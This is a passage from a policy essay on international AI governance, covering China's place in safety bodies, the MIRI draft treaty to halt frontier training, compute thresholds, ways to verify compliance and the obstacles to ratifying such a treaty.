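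The network completed its first joint guidance in the summer of 2026. Among other things, the guidance explains how to make test results comparable, as AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. A limit on capabilities would depend on comparable results. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in one attempt out of ten. A tester who allows one attempt per task will report a 10 percent success rate, while one who allows ten will find that the model succeeds at least once about 65 percent of the time. If an agreement banned models that scored above 50 percent, the same model would be legal in a country that used the first method and illegal in a country that used the second.

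China isn't a member of the network. Chinese experts talk to its members but don't help write its guidance. In 2025 China set up its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links existing Chinese institutions. The Carnegie Endowment found that the association's main job was to represent China in international discussions, including with the other institutes, and that it didn't seem equipped to test frontier models. In July 2026 a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing methods.

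Chinese participation is stronger in the International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned and Bengio also chairs. Over 100 experts contributed to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*), and China, 28 other countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated an adviser. *Time* reported that the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second.

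Governments can use the report as a shared account of the facts. Experts cited by Tanner and colleagues noted that its main categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and harm to whole systems) also appear in Chinese AI law. But an American official who wants to dismiss the report can now say that the United States never endorsed it.

### Could other countries host the work, or press for a slowdown?

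The Gulf states are probably the most likely hosts for work that a slowdown displaced, because they have money, energy and a growing supply of chips, though researchers would be harder to move than the computing. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. Running for two months at 30 percent of full speed, 35,000 of these chips could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the threshold in California's law. The US government could refuse to license more, but the chips already installed would keep working.

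South Korea could host such work too. Nvidia agreed in 2025 to supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and companies there. Japan and India are also building large data centres. Britain already hosts such work, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A British law could therefore directly slow part of an American company's research.

Few of these governments show signs of wanting a slowdown. India used its summit to promote wider access to AI and to present itself as a counterweight to the United States and China, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for independence at Davos in January 2026, arguing that middle powers must act together so that nobody forces them to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". The nearest thing to an official bloc on safety is the cooperation with Canada and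 Britain that von der Leyen promised in September.

Some campaigners want much more. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, proposes that middle powers agree to oppose superintelligence and restrict trade with those who keep building it. The pressure would grow as more countries joined.

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could in theory stop the supply of new frontier chips by acting together, but South Korea, Japan and Taiwan depend on American military protection, and the Dutch learned from the Nexperia dispute how quickly China can retaliate. These countries could more realistically support a slowdown that the United States and China had already agreed to, by refusing to host the work it displaced.

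### Statements or groundwork?

Critics say these meetings produce only statements, and the record largely supports this. Ministers promised in Seoul to work on risk thresholds, but the subject was dropped at the next summit. The UN panel also calls the existing summits and forums "thematic, partial and ad hoc", though it has an interest in saying so because it suggests a permanent UN platform as one remedy.

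Supporters answer that governments can't limit something they haven't defined, and the promises companies made in Seoul give them a good example. Those promises included publishing safety frameworks, and less than two years later, in January 2026, California began requiring large developers to publish one. Some companies already had frameworks, so the promises weren't the only cause, but they helped make the practice normal enough for legislators to require it.

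Graylin found some Chinese interest in going further. Several people he met in Shanghai expressed support, unprompted, for an international standard for safety testing like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Others pointed to the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which gave the American and Soviet navies common signals and rules for avoiding collisions without limiting how many ships either could build. A shared list of AI incidents could work the same way. The two sides would have to check that they agreed on what counts as an incident, however, because contacts close to Chinese regulators told Graylin that "safety" in China mostly means security and control of information.

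Developing shared tests does not make governments willing to use them. In 1976 seismologists from both sides of the Cold War began working together on ways to detect underground nuclear explosions. Governments agreed on a complete test ban only in 1996, after the Cold War had ended, and then adopted a monitoring system that drew on the seismologists' work. If both sides had wanted a ban in 1976, they would have had to wait for the detection methods to be developed.

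AI testers are in a worse position because the Americans and Europeans are writing their guidance without the Chinese. Testers from all three could start with a few narrow joint tests, such as whether a model gives expert help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to have that help.

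## Draft treaties for a halt, and how compliance could be checked

No agreement that governments have signed so far limits how capable an AI model may become, but researchers outside government have drafted treaties that would. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which has fifteen articles with commentary. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in catastrophe. Scher and colleagues accept that governments aren't yet willing to adopt the draft, but it is still useful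 because it sets out what each country would have to do in a verified halt.

### The MIRI draft

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council on which each has a veto. A technical body under the council would keep registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Other countries could join, but they would get a vote only if the council admitted them. The limits on training are as follows:

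| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, after seeing the code and data |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that already exists | Ban above 10²³ FLOP |

Scher and colleagues set the cap low to leave a wide margin, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the cap allows, and GPT-4 took about twenty times as much. The last rule is meant to stop people from training published models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro much further.

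**Registration.** Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered facility. Each government would have 120 days to list these clusters, with the chips' locations and serial numbers where available, and would update the list every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed. Companies could keep their chips and continue running existing models, so today's chatbots would stay available.

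Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could monitor registered sites continuously. A country that suspected a hidden site could request a "challenge inspection", and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year. But the council decides by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters used as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Any serious negotiation would have to fix the draft's consensus rule.

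The draft restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose models, training spread over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in former AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Officials could plausibly keep track of that many people, but would find it much harder to tell what a small group was working on.

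The MIRI draft treaty doesn't say how many countries must ratify it before it takes effect, although its registration deadlines run from that date. If only the United States and China had to ratify, Europe could continue developing AI at first. If every chipmaking country had to, any one of them could block the agreement. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has never taken effect because 44 named countries must ratify it and some, including the United States and China, haven't. The MIRI draft gives countries a strong reason to join, since members would deny AI chips to non-members. Taiwan could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

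**Sanctions.** The council could order extra monitoring, make a violator give up hardware or call for economic sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre, even in a country that never joined, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that states already do this, as when Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and that written conditions make abuse less likely. But the United States and China have nuclear weapons and Iran does not, and it's hard to imagine either Washington or Beijing treating a strike on its own territory as lawful enforcement.

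A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. The drafters found no real precedent for this requirement. A government that had decided to leave would probably ignore it, so the other members would have to rely on the threat of force.

### Milder designs, and what Chinese scholars propose

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose letting companies keep all their chips but limiting how many they use to develop better models. In their example, a company cuts this research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute and uses most of the difference to serve customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is too short to make AI safe and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

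This design avoids most of the cost of idle data centres. However, it caps only a share of compute, so a company that doubled its chips could double its research and still comply. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) also points out that a company could get around almost any limit of this kind by doing the forbidden work on chips that auditors don't watch. Even this milder design therefore needs a fairly complete register of chips.

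One country could start a halt alone. If the United States did so, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and, as AI Futures Project points out, less advanced methods to steal. They could still make their own discoveries.

*US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a conditional treaty, whose restrictions would apply only when a serious threat such as loss of control gets close. Governments that disagree about when superintelligence will arrive could sign it, but they would still have to agree on what counts as "close". Scher and colleagues object that there is no reliable warning of such a threat. They add that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to police its use as well as further training, which is harder than policing training alone.

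Chinese scholars also made proposals in 2026, but the most prominent ones concern crises and military use. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants to bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack the systems that control them, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same words for different levels of machine autonomy. That would help clarify the vague military understanding that Bessent described in November.

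In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection from Tsinghua University, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) recommend joint discussions on safety testing and better communication about incidents. Sun Chenghao warns that verification problems and a lack of trust already complicate arms control, and suggests starting with less sensitive subjects. Neither he nor Xiao Qian proposes a cap on training.

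Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and in April 2026 he told a panel with Bernie Sanders that there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects such statements along with milder ones by officials. China's UN ambassador said in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", which is far short of agreeing to press it now. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned in November 2026 that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival but didn't call for slowing down.

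### How many chips a forbidden run needs

Inspectors' chances of catching a violation depend first on its size. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts. If a training run uses 40 percent of that speed, each chip performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days.

| Size of run | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
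|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

The first of these sites uses as much electricity as about 37,000 American homes, and the last uses as much as a few hundred. A country breaking the treaty could use fewer chips by taking longer, and would need about 8,000 chips to complete the largest run over a year.

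Inspectors would mainly need to watch large data centres, which governments already know about, to enforce a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. They would also have to find clusters that fit into an ordinary office building to enforce MIRI's cap of 10²⁴, which is why MIRI set the registration limit at 16 chips. At the speed in this example, 16 chips would need about five years to reach that cap. Scher and colleagues put it at two years because they assume less precise arithmetic, which runs faster.

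### Checking compliance in layers

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking that registered chips do only what their owners declare and checking that nobody has a large number of unregistered chips. They recommend using several independent methods, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the others.

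| Method | What it can reveal | State of the method in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Usable, but with large gaps |
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centres are | Usable for sites above about 10,000 chips |
| Inspections | Which chips a site holds | Usable as soon as governments allow them |
| Reporting by the chip itself | What the chip has been doing | Not yet secure against a government |
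| Sensors and taps attached to chips | Whether activity matches the owner's declaration | Still needs development |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites, runs and research | Usable, with uncertain results |

Production records are a good place to start because few companies make the essential parts of AI chips. Inspectors could follow each new chip from TSMC's factories and the memory makers to a registered site. But the records don't cover every chip that already exists. If SemiAnalysis is right that smugglers have brought at least 750,000 restricted chips into China, about 4 percent of them would be enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Tracking the chips Huawei makes in China would require inspectors in Chinese factories.

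Satellites can spot the substations, transmission lines and waste heat of a large data centre. A government could try to hide one inside an aluminium smelter, which also uses a great deal of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting smelters too. They think sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

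Inspectors inside a data centre would easily recognise it as one, but they would also need to know what its chips were doing. Training one large model usually requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables between groups of chips, which would allow answering questions but hinder training. This works less well than it used to, because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes, and the attempts need little communication between chips.

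**On-chip reporting** would give the clearest view if both governments could trust it. Baker and colleagues concluded that determined states could probably get around it, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a secure version would take two to five years to develop. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that can report a chip's location, but an owner with something to hide could choose not to install it. China is also suspicious of such features. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

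Devices outside the chip may be easier to agree on, because both governments could examine a network tap or power meter before anyone installed it, and some versions would fit existing chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that physical inspections can often replace technical methods that don't exist yet. Relying on inspections makes verification possible sooner, but also much more intrusive.

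**Whistleblowers** are most useful against large projects, because more people could report them. DeepSeek's V3 paper listed 199 authors. If each of 200 people had a 1 percent chance of reporting a secret project within a year, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 87 percent, compared with about 10 percent for a project of ten people. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, and the EU's AI Office has a confidential reporting channel. A Chinese employee who told foreign inspectors about a secret state project would risk prison, so the MIRI draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum.

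### Why a fixed cap weakens

A fixed cap on compute limits capability less over time, because researchers keep finding methods that produce better models with the same compute. Three measurements give some idea of how quickly these methods are improving, though each measures something different.

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen about threefold a year. They measured how well language models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted text, and did not test the models on useful tasks. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

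In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested individual inventions from the same period by training small models with and without them. They could explain only a small part of the total improvement this way. Most of the rest came from methods that save much more compute in large models than in small ones. This suggests that someone with a few hidden chips benefits less from past inventions than the threefold average implies.

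According to Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about a fifth of the training compute of GPT-4, which came out 22 months earlier, and scored much higher on tests. Part of that gain came from the extra computing R1 does when answering, rather than from better training methods.

If training efficiency kept tripling each year, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model after four years as good as one that takes 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The technical body could lower the limits to compensate, but to give the same protection, the 16-chip registration limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor home computers. The MIRI draft restricts research mainly to prevent this.

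Progress would probably slow under a halt even if some researchers ignored the ban, because they could no longer test ideas in the largest models. But the draft lets existing models keep running, and those models can do research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that AI systems were not obviously capable of contributing much to this research, but by September 2026 Dario Amodei was citing AI's help in building its successors as a reason to slow down. A treaty written now would also have to restrict what people use existing models for. Inspectors would need to see some of the work to check compliance.

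### What the 1963 test ban left out

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain faced a similar problem when they negotiated a ban on nuclear tests. Tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive dust that other countries could collect, but from a distance a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In August 1963, without resolving this dispute, the three countries banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal.

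The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout. It did much less to slow the arms race, since the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests afterwards, underground. China and France didn't sign, and China tested its first bomb in the atmosphere the following year.

An AI treaty on the same principle would cover only what outsiders can see, such as the release of a model and, usually, a very large data centre. A first agreement could therefore ban the release of models above a tested level of ability and limit the size of new data centres. It would leave out small training runs, research into better methods and the use of unreleased models inside companies. Companies would then have a strong reason to shift their work to those areas, as nuclear weapons designers moved their tests underground.

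The comparison also fails because a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is itself a violation, whereas a busy data centre may be training a forbidden model or running a permitted one, and satellite images can't show which. To check a ban on large training runs at existing sites, governments would therefore have to allow inspectors or monitoring devices inside. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would at least keep the number of sites manageable.

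The 1963 treaty took less than a year to enter into force once the negotiators dropped the hardest part, and later treaties went further. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a similar sequence for AI. The two governments would first track their own chips and research, then open secure channels and warn each other of large training runs, and only later test inspection methods and agree on limits. The incident channel of September 2026 belongs to the second stage, but neither government has yet promised to announce its training runs.

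### Ratifying and enforcing it in three systems

**In the United States**, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. The Senate approved a partial nuclear test ban by 80 votes to 19 in 1963, but rejected a complete one by 51 to 48 in 1999. A president could instead ask both chambers to approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, as Richard Nixon did with the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. This needs only a simple majority in each chamber, although a filibuster could raise the threshold in the Senate to 60 votes. Either way, Congress would have to pass a law to bind private companies. The Sanders–Casar bill would do part of this, but it can't bind China.

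American courts would also hear challenges. The government would have to compensate companies if it took their chips, and the research restrictions would conflict with the right to publish. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided how far such secrecy can go. Congress might also add exceptions, as it did in the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. China would probably demand the same right.

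The European Commission could not commit the EU to a treaty by itself. The EU has power over trade and the internal market, but its treaties leave national security to the member states. An agreement that covered both military and civilian data centres would probably need the approval of the European Parliament, the Council and all 27 national parliaments. The EU's trade agreement with Canada, signed in 2016, still lacked several national ratifications in 2025. Governments can apply the trade parts of such an agreement before every country has ratified it, but inspections of French or German military sites would have to wait for ratification.

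Europe has a useful model in Euratom, the European nuclear community, whose inspectors have checked civilian nuclear material in member countries for decades. A similar body could inspect European data centres and share its findings with the Americans and Chinese. European governments would be more likely to agree if they had a vote on the Executive Council, which the MIRI draft doesn't give them.

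**In China**, ratification would be easier than admitting foreign inspectors, because the legislature's standing committee follows the leadership. But China has admitted inspectors before. *Local detours on a narrow path* cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects Chinese nuclear sites alongside Chinese regulators. That precedent is limited because China, as a recognised nuclear power, chooses which civilian sites are eligible for inspection. International inspections of Chinese chemical plants are a closer precedent, because the chemical weapons treaty gives China no special status.

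AI inspectors would need far more access than either group. Under the MIRI draft, an American official would sit in a Chinese data centre, read the training code and decide whether a run could start. A Chinese official would do the same at OpenAI. Each government would suspect the other's inspectors of stealing trade secrets. Inspectors from a third country, using equipment that both sides had examined, might be easier to accept, though each government would still want its own experts to confirm the results.

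### Secret projects, concentrated power and lost benefits

Critics worry most about cheating. Ten thousand hidden chips would exceed MIRI's cap on training compute in about three days while drawing only 14 megawatts. But a cheater would gain little from a single run that size, because anyone can already download better models. Overtaking the frontier would require much more compute. With xAI's methods, 10,000 chips would take about four years to repeat the training of Grok 4, which is already an old model. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would have all that time to find the project.

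This defence is fairly strong against a government that starts from nothing, but weaker against one that uses better methods to improve a published model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which takes fewer chips and people. The second kind of cheating would matter more the longer a halt lasted, so a halt of one or two years is considerably easier to verify than the decades-long halt MIRI has in mind.

Other critics fear that a government could use the treaty's powers to punish dissidents or protect favoured companies. Two governments would control the world's supply of AI chips, approve most serious training runs and keep lists of researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That is a good argument for people who already expect superintelligence soon, but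 anyone else would be accepting certain surveillance to prevent a speculative danger. Baker and colleagues suggest confining checks to very large computing sites and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. MIRI's 16-chip limit would cover much smaller sites, including university laboratories.

A halt would also lead to deaths if better AI would have found treatments sooner. The draft permits specialised medical research, and existing models could still help scientists. But some discoveries may need more capable general models, and the ban on better chips would make even permitted work more expensive. Scher and colleagues accept these losses because they consider a 10 percent risk of extinction intolerable. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million could reasonably reject the whole treaty. Someone in between might support a short halt but not a long one, because each further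 year would delay more treatments and the extra safety research might not succeed.
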